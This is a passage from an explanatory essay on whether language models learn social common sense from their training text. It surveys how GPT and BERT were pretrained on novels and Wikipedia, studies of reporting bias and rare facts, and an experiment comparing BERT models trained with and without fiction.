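# Social common sense in language models: what they learn from Wikipedia and fiction, and how far it can be trusted

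## What social common sense is, and why predicting text might teach it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a passage or fill a gap in it. The systems behind today's chatbots began as models of this kind, yet people now ask them how to word a condolence letter, whether a friend will take offence at a joke, or how voters will react to a new tax. Good answers require social common sense, the everyday knowledge of how people usually feel, think, act and judge one another, which most adults share and seldom state. Most adults know, for instance, that a guest who keeps glancing at the clock would like to leave. The models learned whatever social common sense they have during training, not from rules written by engineers. For two influential models of 2018, the main training text was self-published novels and Wikipedia.

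### Four parts of social common sense

Researchers do not fully agree on what common sense is. Bhargava and Ng (2022), in their survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, take it to be the information about everyday life that most people accept. On this view, questions about common sense have right answers, so a test can use an answer key. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) follows the human sciences and treats common sense as the beliefs that members of a community share, whether or not they are true. The study therefore asked people and models whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. The second question is useful for manners and feelings, because a man can think thank-you notes are pointless and still know that his aunt expects one.

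Social common sense has at least four parts, and a person or a model can be good at one and bad at another. The first is norms, the shared judgments about what people ought to do, such as that whoever finishes the office milk should buy more. The second is knowledge of familiar sequences of events. Diners order, eat, pay and leave, so one who leaves straight after eating has either forgotten to pay or is avoiding it. The third is inference about other people's minds. A man patting his pockets at his own front door probably cannot find his key, and probably believed until a moment ago that he had it. The fourth is knowledge of how often people do things. For example, people brush their teeth most days and hardly ever quarrel with a stranger on a bus.

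Research on social common sense in language models has mostly looked at what people think and feel, and at what happens before and after an event. *SocialIQA* (2019), a multiple-choice test of social reasoning, asks about motives, emotional reactions and what probably happened just before or after some event. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) explains that these questions fall under nine headings. Six concern the person who acts (what they needed beforehand, what they intended, what they will do next) and three concern how everyone else reacts and is affected. This is close to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. How often people do things has received less attention. Bhargava and Ng class the frequency of events under reasoning about time, not social reasoning. But frequency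 is essential for forecasting a survey or an election, because a model could correctly describe what people should do, and why they might not, and still badly misjudge how many of them do it.

### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text, or corpus. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, so developers can use as much text as they can collect.

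The company OpenAI used next-word prediction for the first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described in 2018. The model works from left to right through stretches of 512 tokens. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens that came earlier, and the training procedure looks up the token that really stood there. The aim is to make the following sum as large as possible over the whole corpus:

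Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the real tokens more probable. OpenAI went through its corpus 100 times. The finished model had a perplexity of 18.4 on that corpus, meaning its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

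Google's BERT, which came out later the same year, learned by filling gaps. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They usually replaced the selected tokens with a blank marker. Because the marker never appears when people later use the model, they replaced a tenth of the selected tokens with random ones and left another tenth unchanged. BERT was also trained to classify whether one sentence followed another in the source or came from elsewhere in the corpus, and its final accuracy was 97% to 98%.

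Neither exercise is specifically about people, but an invented sentence shows why either might teach a model something about them: "Dana had forgotten her sister's birthday again, so on the way home she stopped to buy flowers and practised an apology." A next-word model that has learned only what people tend to buy on the way home would rank milk, bread and petrol highest after "buy", and might give "flowers" a probability of 2%. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real word, here about 3.9. A model that in some way represents that Dana has let her sister down and wants to make up for it might give "flowers" 30%, for a penalty of 1.2. A gap-filling model might be given the same sentence with "forgotten" blanked out. "Remembered" fits the grammar just as well, but the apology at the end rules it out. Over billions of tokens, training favours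 whatever lowers the penalty, including some grasp of motives.

Other ways of predicting the text can work equally well. "Birthday" and "flowers" often appear together, so a model could raise its estimate of "flowers" from that association without representing Dana's guilt. Predicting a single sentence well therefore doesn't show whether the model represents her guilt or relies on the association.

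An early result suggested that pretraining helped with everyday stories. In the Story Cloze Test, a model chooses the right ending of a short story from two candidates. Radford and colleagues' GPT scored 86.5%, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system. But they had also trained GPT on labelled examples of the task, and they did not train an otherwise identical model on a different kind of text. The gain is therefore evidence that pretraining followed by training on the task helps, but not that novels in particular were responsible.

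### From novels to the open web

Radford and colleagues trained their model on novels because they wanted long unbroken stretches of text, so that it could learn to use distant context. The obvious alternative of similar size had its sentences shuffled. They used BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand self-published novels that researchers in Toronto and at MIT had put together a few years earlier to match film dialogue with passages from books.

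The collection was an odd sample of human life. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the original files and found 7,185 different books, where the creators had reported 11,038; the rest were duplicates. All were free, fairly long books from the e-book site Smashwords, and they made up about 2% of what the site had published by 2014. Romance accounted for 26.1% of the collection and fantasy for 13.6%, and a separate vampire category contained 600 books. Many of the files carried notices forbidding redistribution.

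Google's team trained BERT on the same novels and on the running text of English Wikipedia, which also consists of whole documents with their text in order. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) call the lasting presence of novels in training data "a striking historical accident". They write that engineers commonly believe fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations. Hardly anyone had examined that belief before Roland and So compared BERT models trained with and without the novels.

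Later corpora mixed many more sources. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, has 22. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues explained why they chose most of them. They included books for long-range context and coherent storytelling, film subtitles for natural dialogue, and Wikipedia for clean expository prose. They valued Wikipedia enough to include three copies, but it still made up only 1.5% of the total. Books made up ten times that share, mostly from a mixture of fiction and nonfiction copied from a private file-sharing site. Meta trained LLaMA on some 170,000 books, about a third of them fiction, according to a count in *The Atlantic* that Roland and So cite.

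Then the demand for text outgrew such collections. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes corpora of trillions of tokens that come overwhelmingly from web crawls, with comparatively small additions such as Wikipedia. The best-documented recent example is the training data for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published the whole recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025). The table compares the data from the model's first training stage with the earlier corpora.

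| Training text | Wikipedia | Books | General web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT (2018), by design | none | 100% | none |
| BERT (2018), share of words | 76% | 24% | none |
| The Pile (2020), share of bytes | 1.5% | 15% | 28% |
| Olmo 3 (2025), share of tokens | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) | no separate source | 76% |

Most of the remainder in Olmo 3 is academic papers and computer code. The amount of Wikipedia text has changed much less than its share of the training data. BERT had 2.5 billion words of it. Olmo 3 has 2.5 billion tokens, which is somewhat less text, and these make up only about one in 2,400 of its training tokens. OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, looks similar. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model saw a given text in training, lists seven pretraining sources for OLMo 2, including Wikipedia and Wikibooks but no collection of novels.

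Stories and encyclopaedia-like articles still get in as web pages. Wettig and colleagues sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by type of page, using a small classifier that imitates a much larger model's judgments. Creative writing, which includes short stories, chapters of novels, poems and lyrics, made up 1.9%. Neutral, Wikipedia-style reference articles made up 3.6%. Personal blogs, where people write about their own lives and opinions, made up 22.9%, about twelve times the share of creative writing. Comment sections made up another 8.3%.

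Filtering shifts the balance again. One popular filter, which keeps pages of educational value, raised reference articles from 3.6% to 15.2% of the selected text and cut pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% to 1.3%. Another filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing. The developers of Olmo 3 chose their web mixture by its effect on test scores, and it leans heavily towards science and software. These choices may well matter more for social knowledge now than whether developers add novels, but that is a guess. These figures are all for open data, and finding out what is in other models' training text is "notoriously difficult", as Roland and So put it.

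### Can text alone be enough?

Many critics doubt that any corpus could teach social common sense. They argue that a model trained on text learns patterns among words but has no contact with the people the words are about. A child finds out that teasing hurts by watching somebody's face fall, while the model has only sentences about it. "Stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, became the catchphrase for this view.

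Bhargava and Ng similarly argue that people learn about the physical world by perceiving and interacting with it, and that static text cannot make up for the lack of either. Their survey reports that BERT filled the gap in "Birds have __ legs" with "four", and that it failed to distinguish what birds can do from what they cannot. These failures come from BERT and its contemporaries, and concern facts about birds rather than social situations. They show that a model can write fluent completions by association while missing what a sentence means, but they don't rule out that a model could get further by predicting text.

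*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a writer as an agent whose beliefs about the world, and desires about how it should be, lead to an intention to communicate something. The writer's words follow from that intention. A corpus is then a record of the behaviour of many agents with different beliefs and desires. The model starts with no fixed beliefs of its own, but the opening of a document narrows down who could have written it. If a restaurant review begins with a forty-minute wait for a menu, its author probably believes the service was bad and wants to warn others, so the review is unlikely to end with "we can't wait to go back". A model that can work out what the author thinks and wants can predict the rest of the text more easily.

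This argument seems right, but it establishes only that text contains evidence about minds and that this evidence would be useful to a sufficiently good predictor. We need experiments to tell whether a particular model has learned from that evidence or relies on associations like the one between "birthday" and "flowers". The argument also needs an extra step for novels, because the novelist is the one acting on real beliefs and wants, while the characters have whatever motives the novelist thought plausible.

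The objection applies more to some of the four parts of social common sense than to others. People constantly argue about norms in print, so even a model without a body or a family can be trained on plenty of text about them. The objection is stronger for frequencies, because people rarely write about ordinary events such as an uneventful bus ride. This gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias, and enlarging the corpus does not by itself shrink it.

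### From base model to assistant

A model fresh from pretraining is called a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the page were a quiz. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, human or automatic ratings, and rewards. Olmo 3 was first trained to imitate model-written answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning came last, in which the model produces answers and the procedure strengthens whatever earns a reward. Post-training is a substantial step. *Olmo 3* reports that it took about 9 days for the largest reasoning model, compared with 47 for everything before it, and the developers later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of processors.

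Suppose an assistant tells Dana to ring her sister and say sorry without making excuses. It may have learned to say this from the many apologies in novels and blogs, from example answers in which a considerate adviser says that sort of thing, or from raters who preferred a warm reply to a blunt one. We can't tell which from the advice alone.

Tests of the base model, before any post-training, suggest that it already has a lot of social knowledge. The larger Olmo 3 base model answers 83.9% of SocialIQA questions correctly in a multiple-choice format where guessing would get about a third. That score can't be attributed to ordinary text alone, because between the main run on web pages and post-training, the developers added a stage they call midtraining. Its 100 billion tokens include question-and-answer material and examples of following instructions. The developers had kept such material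 out of the main run partly because it has a large effect on test scores and can confuse comparisons between sources of text. To find out what Wikipedia or fiction contributes, a researcher has to train models that differ only in that text.

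## What encyclopaedia text teaches, and what it leaves unsaid

Wikipedia is the easier of the two early sources to study, because an encyclopaedia states its facts explicitly and researchers can check whether a model reproduces them. A typical article on a politician gives her date and place of birth, her party, the offices she held, who held them before and after her, and the main events of her public career. Articles on parliaments, ministries and elections cover the institutions around her. A model could learn from enough of these articles that finance ministers present budgets, and that a prime minister who loses a confidence vote usually resigns or calls an election. This is real knowledge about people, but most of it is the official record. The politician's article will give the year she married, but not everyday details of the marriage such as who apologises first after an argument.

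### Fill-in-the-blank facts

The best-known early test of such knowledge is in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned tens of thousands of facts into sentences, blanked out the answer in each, and checked which of about 21,000 words a model ranked first. They used pretrained models with no extra training on the task. The larger version of BERT did best overall.

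One test sentence was "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party." Scholes was a minister in Australia's Labor government of the 1980s. BERT gave "Labour" a probability of about 27%, "Conservative" 20% and "Labor" under 6%, so it failed the item because of a spelling difference. But it isn't clear that BERT had learned anything about Scholes, since "Labour" is a decent guess for any politician with an English-sounding name.

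The main scores show how much guessing could achieve. The last column gives the result of always choosing the most common answer for that kind of fact.

| Facts tested | Number | BERT's first answer correct | Commonest answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| 41 kinds of fact, such as party, profession and capital city | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |
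| Common-sense statements | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Reworded quiz questions | 305 | 17.4% | not tested |

BERT did far better on facts that pair each thing with exactly one other, such as countries and their capitals (74.5% correct), but rarely got birth dates right (1.4%). It scored higher when the answer appeared more often in the training text, but not when the subject did. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences.

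Later researchers treated these scores as minimum estimates of what the models knew. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that phrasing the same fact in several ways raised BERT's results considerably. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that some blanks have more than one good answer. For example, "legs" and "eyes" both complete "Birds have ___". The test is now mostly of historical interest, but it raised a question about guessing that led researchers to count how often each fact appears in the training text.

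### The chancellor and the deputy minister

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in several large corpora that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

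The researchers checked in two ways whether rare questions are simply harder. First, they found that people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions. Then they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run. It barely changed on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy depends on the documents rather than on how hard the questions are.

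Thousands of documents mention Angela Merkel together with her party and her predecessor, so even a mediocre model should get those right. A hypothetical deputy fisheries minister who lasted eight months in a small country's coalition might have only a short article, an appointment notice and a line in a list of the cabinet. If the trivia results carry over, a model like BLOOM would miss most questions about him. Merkel's fame doesn't help with every question about her, because accuracy depends on how often she and the answer appear together. A model may do no better on the name of her first maths teacher than on the deputy minister's party.

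*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions a person or thing under any name, and also with how often it uses the particular name in the question. If newspapers transliterate the deputy minister's name in three ways, each spelling gets only some of his few mentions. The link between frequency and learning is only a tendency, though. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed models during pretraining, found that they forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

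A model that lacks a fact usually gives an answer of the right type anyway. Petroni also had BERT fill in the profession of Paul Toungui, a politician who had been Gabon's finance minister and foreign minister. Its top five answers were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician, and a user who had never heard of Toungui would have no reason to doubt any of them.

More recent models have far more of this stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. Models first had to complete each fact from the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and then answer ordinary questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they had to answer at once, they failed the ordinary questions for 26% to 34%. The standard was strict,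 because a model had to get each fact right in two phrasings and in both directions.

Obscurity now affects retrieval more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Of the stored facts, it could recall 63.3% from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20 points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones. GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the article's order (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). So "What post did he hold?" should be easier than "Who was the deputy fisheries minister?", because the minister's article starts with his name.

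These results make one older estimate look much too gloomy. Kandpal's team had calculated that a model like BLOOM would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. Calderon and colleagues, however, tested only facts that are in Wikipedia, and rarer material still causes trouble. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list real scholarly works on 24 topics, and scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed a curve:

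quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the size of the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On this curve, making a model ten times larger improves its score about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing rural children from dropping out of school, a topic with 32 works. The study is correlational and concerns references rather than politicians, but it suggests that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to teach models about deputy ministers. Looking them up is more efficient. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare facts.

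### Who gets an article

All of this assumes that somebody has written about the person. Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies, puts women at about a fifth of the biographies on English Wikipedia. The gap exists partly because men have held most of the offices that lead to a biography, and partly because of editors' choices. A model trained on the articles can't easily separate the two causes.

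Geographic coverage is just as uneven. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute used 2012 data to map articles about places and events in dozens of languages, and found that slightly over half fell within a circle around Europe that covered about 2.5% of the world's land. The language editions also differ greatly in size. The English edition has more than seven million articles, while the Swahili edition has about a hundred thousand, although Swahili has tens of millions of speakers.

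Adding web pages may help less than one would hope, because the English web tends to have thin coverage of the same topics as Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues compared how well five English corpora covered the same trivia questions, and the rankings for Wikipedia and the other four had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists cultural knowledge and knowledge that changes over time among the areas where models keep failing, and facts about a deputy minister in a small country fall into both.

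### More murders than breaths

Written text tends to leave out people's ordinary behaviour, even when the people are famous. Gordon and Van Durme named this pattern reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web pages, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races, including elections, have at least as many losers as winners. They also recount that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had on record from that time was famous.

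They attributed the bias to people leaving out what the listener already knows and talking about what is interesting. They also proposed that the bias differs between encyclopaedias and fiction, but did not measure this.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can get. Suppose the 10,000 adults of a town each thank a cashier 100 times a year, and one in 100,000 of those million thank-yous gets into print, giving ten mentions. In the same year two customers punch a cashier, and each punch produces fifty mentions in news stories, court reports and comments, giving a hundred. Anyone judging by the text would think punching cashiers is ten times as common as thanking them. Thanking is actually 500,000 times as common, so the estimate is off by a factor of five million. Doubling the amount of text doubles both counts and leaves the error unchanged. Correcting it requires knowing how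 likely each act is to be written down, which the counts alone don't show.

Language models do more than count, so they might correct for some of this. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compares how often about twenty actions and events really occur in an American's life with how often they appear in web text, and with the scores that models gave them in sentences such as "The person is ___." The table includes RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more web text. Each figure is a share of the total for its source.

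| | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 24% | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Being murdered | under a billionth of 1% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

Both models gave breathing a larger share than the web text did, which reduces the bias, but they also gave murder a larger share, which makes it worse. Over the whole list, the models were further from real life than the raw word counts were, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of proportions (3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT, against 2.94 for the word counts).

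The outcomes the models made up were similarly mixed. When prompted with a man getting a parking ticket, the first GPT wrote that he had to pay it, while the larger GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested.

Shwartz and Choi conclude that models partly overcome reporting bias but amplify it for rare, newsworthy events. The claim about amplification needs some caution, because a model's score for a word is not really an estimate of how often something happens, and the comparison text was Google's collection of web pages, not the models' training text. They also suggest that BERT overestimates dying because Wikipedia has so many articles about dead people. Their own figures don't support this well. Dying scores 3.7% in BERT but 16.6% in RoBERTa, even though Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of RoBERTa's training text.

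Work on colour suggests that larger models do better. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the models of its day exaggerated the bias in text about the colours of objects by 5% to 6% on average. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that much bigger models, including GPT-3, could overcome some of that bias. Text can mislead people too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say. But an object's typical colour is a single fact, and it is harder to learn from text how often people thank, snub or forgive each other. Progress on colour doesn't show that models have learned this.

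### Getting at what nobody writes down

Writers do mention ordinary facts in passing. Someone who complains that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two, and someone who is surprised that a dropped glass didn't break implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme recommended collecting such hints. A language model trained on billions of sentences might pick them up without anyone writing rules to find them.

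Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, tried to extract this knowledge from BERT. They started from candidate facts in three parts, such as "musician", "capable of" and "play musical instrument". GPT-2 picked the most natural way to put each into a sentence, and BERT then supplied the probabilities for a score:

λ log p(tail | head, relation) − log p(tail | relation)

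The head is "musician" and the tail is "play musical instrument". The first term measures how well the tail fits a sentence about musicians. The second subtracts how likely the tail is when the word "musician" is hidden, so phrases that fit almost anywhere get low scores. The researchers tuned the weight λ.

On a standard set of common-sense facts the method scored 78.8, behind the 89.2 of a system trained on similar facts. On new material it did better than the trained systems. It ranked 3,000 candidate statements that earlier researchers had extracted from Wikipedia, and human judges rated its top 100. Their average rating was 3.00 out of 4, where 3 meant "sometimes true", compared with 2.61 for the best of the trained systems. Some of those 100 were true without being common sense, including a statement about vector bundles, which are objects in advanced geometry. The result shows that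 BERT could help sort sensible statements from silly ones, but not whether it had worked out anything its training text never stated.

In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) tested whether BERT acquires common sense by drawing inferences from its training text. They trained a BERT model on Wikipedia and BookCorpus and, at twenty points during training, added statements such as "A bird can fly" to a batch of text. If the model were drawing inferences, the added sentence should have made "A robin can fly" more probable, and this effect should have grown as training went on. The effect did not grow, and by the end the added sentence raised the probability of the right answer no more than that of a deliberately wrong one. In the second half of training, learning that birds can fly raised the probability that a robin is a fish by more than the probability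 that it is a bird. The researchers concluded that BERT had picked up its common sense from words that occur together.

That is a serious problem for knowledge that people seldom state, but the study covers one small model and one kind of inference, about the properties of things. After training on labelled examples, the same model judged similar inferences correctly 89% of the time. Today's models can easily explain why a robin can fly, but it is less certain that they use such inferences during pretraining to fill gaps in their social knowledge, for instance by working out that a deputy minister hates being laughed at because most people do.

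Another approach is to find text that states the obvious. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, collected 496 books for children aged one to six. Basic statements such as "alligators are green" were about five times as frequent per word in these books as in ordinary web text. In English Wikipedia, they found more mentions of cold fires than of hot ones.

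Further training on the children's books, only two megabytes of text, raised BERT's share of correct first answers on one set of everyday facts from 32.7% to 37.4%. On another set the share fell from 18.8% to 17.7%, and the researchers call the overall gains modest. Before the extra training, BERT completed "Bears ___" with "Club" and fragments of words. Afterwards its suggestions included "eat", "walk" and "sleep", but also "sing", "dance" and "kiss". The tests were mostly about animals and objects, so it is still a guess that books that explain why a character is sad would teach a model about feelings.

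### Knowing how it ended

Wikipedia's accounts of politics also leave out much of how politicians reach decisions, and adding more facts might not fix this. Suppose a minister resigns. Her article will give the date, her successor and the reason in her letter, perhaps that she wanted more time with her family. It probably won't describe the weekend before, when she rang six colleagues to count her supporters and believed until Sunday night that she would keep her job. Wikipedia requires published sources, and few people publish that sort of thing while it still matters. A model trained on such articles would see many decisions and the public reasons for them, but not much of the doubt, bargaining and miscalculation behind them.

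Encyclopaedia writers also know how events turned out. An article on a government that fell will pick out the quarrels that led to its fall, while similar quarrels in governments that survived may get a line or no mention. A model trained on these articles could treat a cabinet quarrel as a stronger sign of collapse than it is. Forecasting politics is a different task from predicting the next sentence of an account written after the event.

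There are good objections to this. Historians have tapes and minutes of some secret deliberations, such as those in the White House during the Cuban missile crisis, and Wikipedia's articles draw on their work. Many training corpora also include memoirs, diaries and news reports written at the time. A capable model may also work out private motives from public behaviour, as people do. How much encyclopaedic hindsight distorts a model's political judgment is therefore an open question, which so far has not been tested directly. One could train two otherwise identical models, one on reports written before the outcomes of a set of political crises were known and the other on encyclopaedia articles written afterwards, and compare their forecasts for crises neither had seen.

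## What changes when novels are added to the training text

Novels include much that encyclopaedia articles leave out. A novelist can spend a whole chapter on the weekend before a minister resigns. Roland and So ran the most direct published experiment on what a model gains from training on novels.

Roland and So trained two copies of BERT. They trained the first, the Wiki Model, on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, and the second, the Full Model, on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, roughly the mixture in the original BERT. The novels came from Smashwords, the site that had supplied BookCorpus. All other settings were the same. They decided against training a model on novels alone because much of what it learned would have been ordinary English, which a model also learns from Wikipedia.

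Both models were trained on 2 billion words, so the amount of text can't explain any difference between them. But the Full Model had a quarter less Wikipedia, so strictly speaking the experiment measures the effect of replacing encyclopaedia articles with novels.

### One bit per word

Before training, Roland and So set aside a tenth of the articles and a tenth of the novels. They later drew hundred-word passages from this unseen text, hid one word at a time, and had each model predict it from the words on both sides.

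| | Wiki Model | Full Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words guessed in Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Hidden words guessed in novels | 54% | 66% |
| Average loss on Wikipedia | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Average loss on novels | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The loss is the average penalty per hidden word, with each penalty calculated as in the example of Dana's flowers. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, or effective number of candidate words. Training on novels cut the perplexity for novels from about 10.8 (e^2.38) to about 5.3 (e^1.66).

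Information theorists measure such a gain in bits, and one bit halves the number of candidates. To convert the difference in loss to bits, one divides it by the natural logarithm of 2:

(2.38 − 1.66) / 0.693 ≈ 1.04

Roland and So, who had the unrounded losses, report 1.03 bits per word. The same calculation for Wikipedia shows that prediction got worse by about 0.23 bits per word, as the number of candidates rose from 5.6 to 6.6.

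This is a large gain, but the Wiki Model correctly guessed more than half the hidden words in novels without training on any novels. Many of the hidden words are common ones such as "the" and "of", which a model can learn from any English text. The Full Model did better on novels than on Wikipedia, although three quarters of its training text was Wikipedia. This is probably because romance and fantasy novels contain fewer dates and unfamiliar names.

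### Pronouns, promises and clenched jaws

As expected, adding novels to the training text made novels easier to predict. It also made about thirty words easier to predict in Wikipedia articles, even though the Full Model did worse on the articles as a whole. These words include eight pronouns, among them "you", "she" and "him"; the words "know", "want", "eyes", "could", "would", "something" and "nothing"; and words that go with dialogue, such as "say" and "asks". Names became harder to predict, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which the Full Model did worst compared with the Wiki Model.

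Roland and So connect this to a debate in literary theory. Catherine Gallagher treats the proper name as the central device of fiction, because it suggests a character's class, region and family without referring to anyone real. James Phelan stresses that readers treat characters as people pursuing their own goals. A pronoun refers back to someone the text has already introduced, so a model choosing between "her" and "him" does better if it tracks which character is which. Roland and So side with Phelan, concluding that novels made BERT better at tracking a person through a text.

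At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Novels use "you" and "she" far more often than encyclopaedia articles do, so the Full Model had many more examples to learn from. The list of improved words also includes "scorer", "eldest" and the signs for pounds and euros. It isn't obvious why training on romance novels would improve these, so a theory of character shouldn't rest on any single word.

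Roland and So also used the models to generate sentences. BERT fills gaps and can't continue a text, so they hid a random word in a sentence, let the model replace it, and repeated this hundreds of times until they had a new sentence. The Wiki Model produced sentences about elections in British India, the eggs of an unnamed bird, and a single that reached number 22 in the charts. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, as in this example: "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits." Another quarter described what characters did or thought.

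This sentence has the form of a quarrel, with an accusation, a reason and a speaker. But people don't promise to blame someone, and killing culprits has little to do with dating people. The model had learned which words appear in quarrels but not how quarrels work. BERT wasn't built for writing, so it would be unfair to expect much more from it. Still, the example shows why talk of blame and promises in a model's output is weak evidence that the model understands either.

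In the last part of the study, Roland and So looked for the passages where novels helped most. They ranked the unseen passages by how much better the Full Model predicted them, then took the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and most came at a turning point in the story. Nearly all included at least one man and one woman. The characters typically try to work out what the others want by reading their faces and gestures.

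One passage comes from *The Courage to Love*, a romance by Christina Tetreault. Mia, who is in hospital after a car accident, tells Sean to go home and rest. The passage begins, "He clenched his jaw tight, a telltale sign he wanted to argue." Mia infers from Sean's face that he wants to argue, and the reader learns this from her. Social common sense requires this sort of inference, which is rare in an encyclopaedia.

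But a model can predict much of this passage without making the inference. Suppose the hidden word is "jaw", and the Wiki Model gives it a probability of 10% while the Full Model gives it 80%. (The probabilities in this paragraph are invented.) The gain is 3 bits, all of it from having learned a stock phrase, since characters in popular fiction often clench their jaws. Now suppose the hidden word is "argue", and the probability rises from 1% to 4%. The gain is only 2 bits, although this is the word that depends on what Sean wants. The average gain of 1.03 bits per word includes both kinds, along with whatever the Full Model learned about quotation marks, contractions and rolling one's eyes. Some of that average certainly comes from style, but nobody has measured how much.

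Roland and So also did not check their finding about several characters against passages picked at random. Most scenes in popular novels have at least two people, so fifty random passages might look much the same.

More importantly, the study did not test either model on questions about people, such as why Sean is angry or what he will do when Mia falls asleep. It also covers only one pair of models, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The models follow a design from 2018 and have only about 110 million parameters each. Larger models trained on trillions of tokens may get the same knowledge from other text, or may learn more from novels than BERT could.

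The comparison also covers only Wikipedia and novels. Half a billion words of personal blogs would also have added plenty of "you", "want" and family quarrels. A third model trained on Wikipedia and blogs would help to separate the effect of fiction from that of any informal writing about people. A fourth could learn from the same novels with their sentences shuffled, which would keep the vocabulary and the descriptions of clenched jaws but destroy the plots. If that model showed most of the 1.03-bit gain, the gain would come mostly from style.

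### Experiments with other kinds of text

No published experiment isolates the effect of fiction on social reasoning. Several experiments have varied the training text in other ways, and a few of them tested the models on questions about people.

The earliest comparison came soon after BERT, in *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (Baevski, Edunov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained the same kind of gap-filling model on web pages, on news, or on BookCorpus and Wikipedia together. They tested the models on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The model trained on 3.3 billion tokens of novels and Wikipedia averaged 79.7. The web model averaged slightly more, 79.9, with a sixth as much data. The news model averaged only 77.3, though it had more data than either. The researchers thought the news model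 did poorly because its training examples were single sentences.

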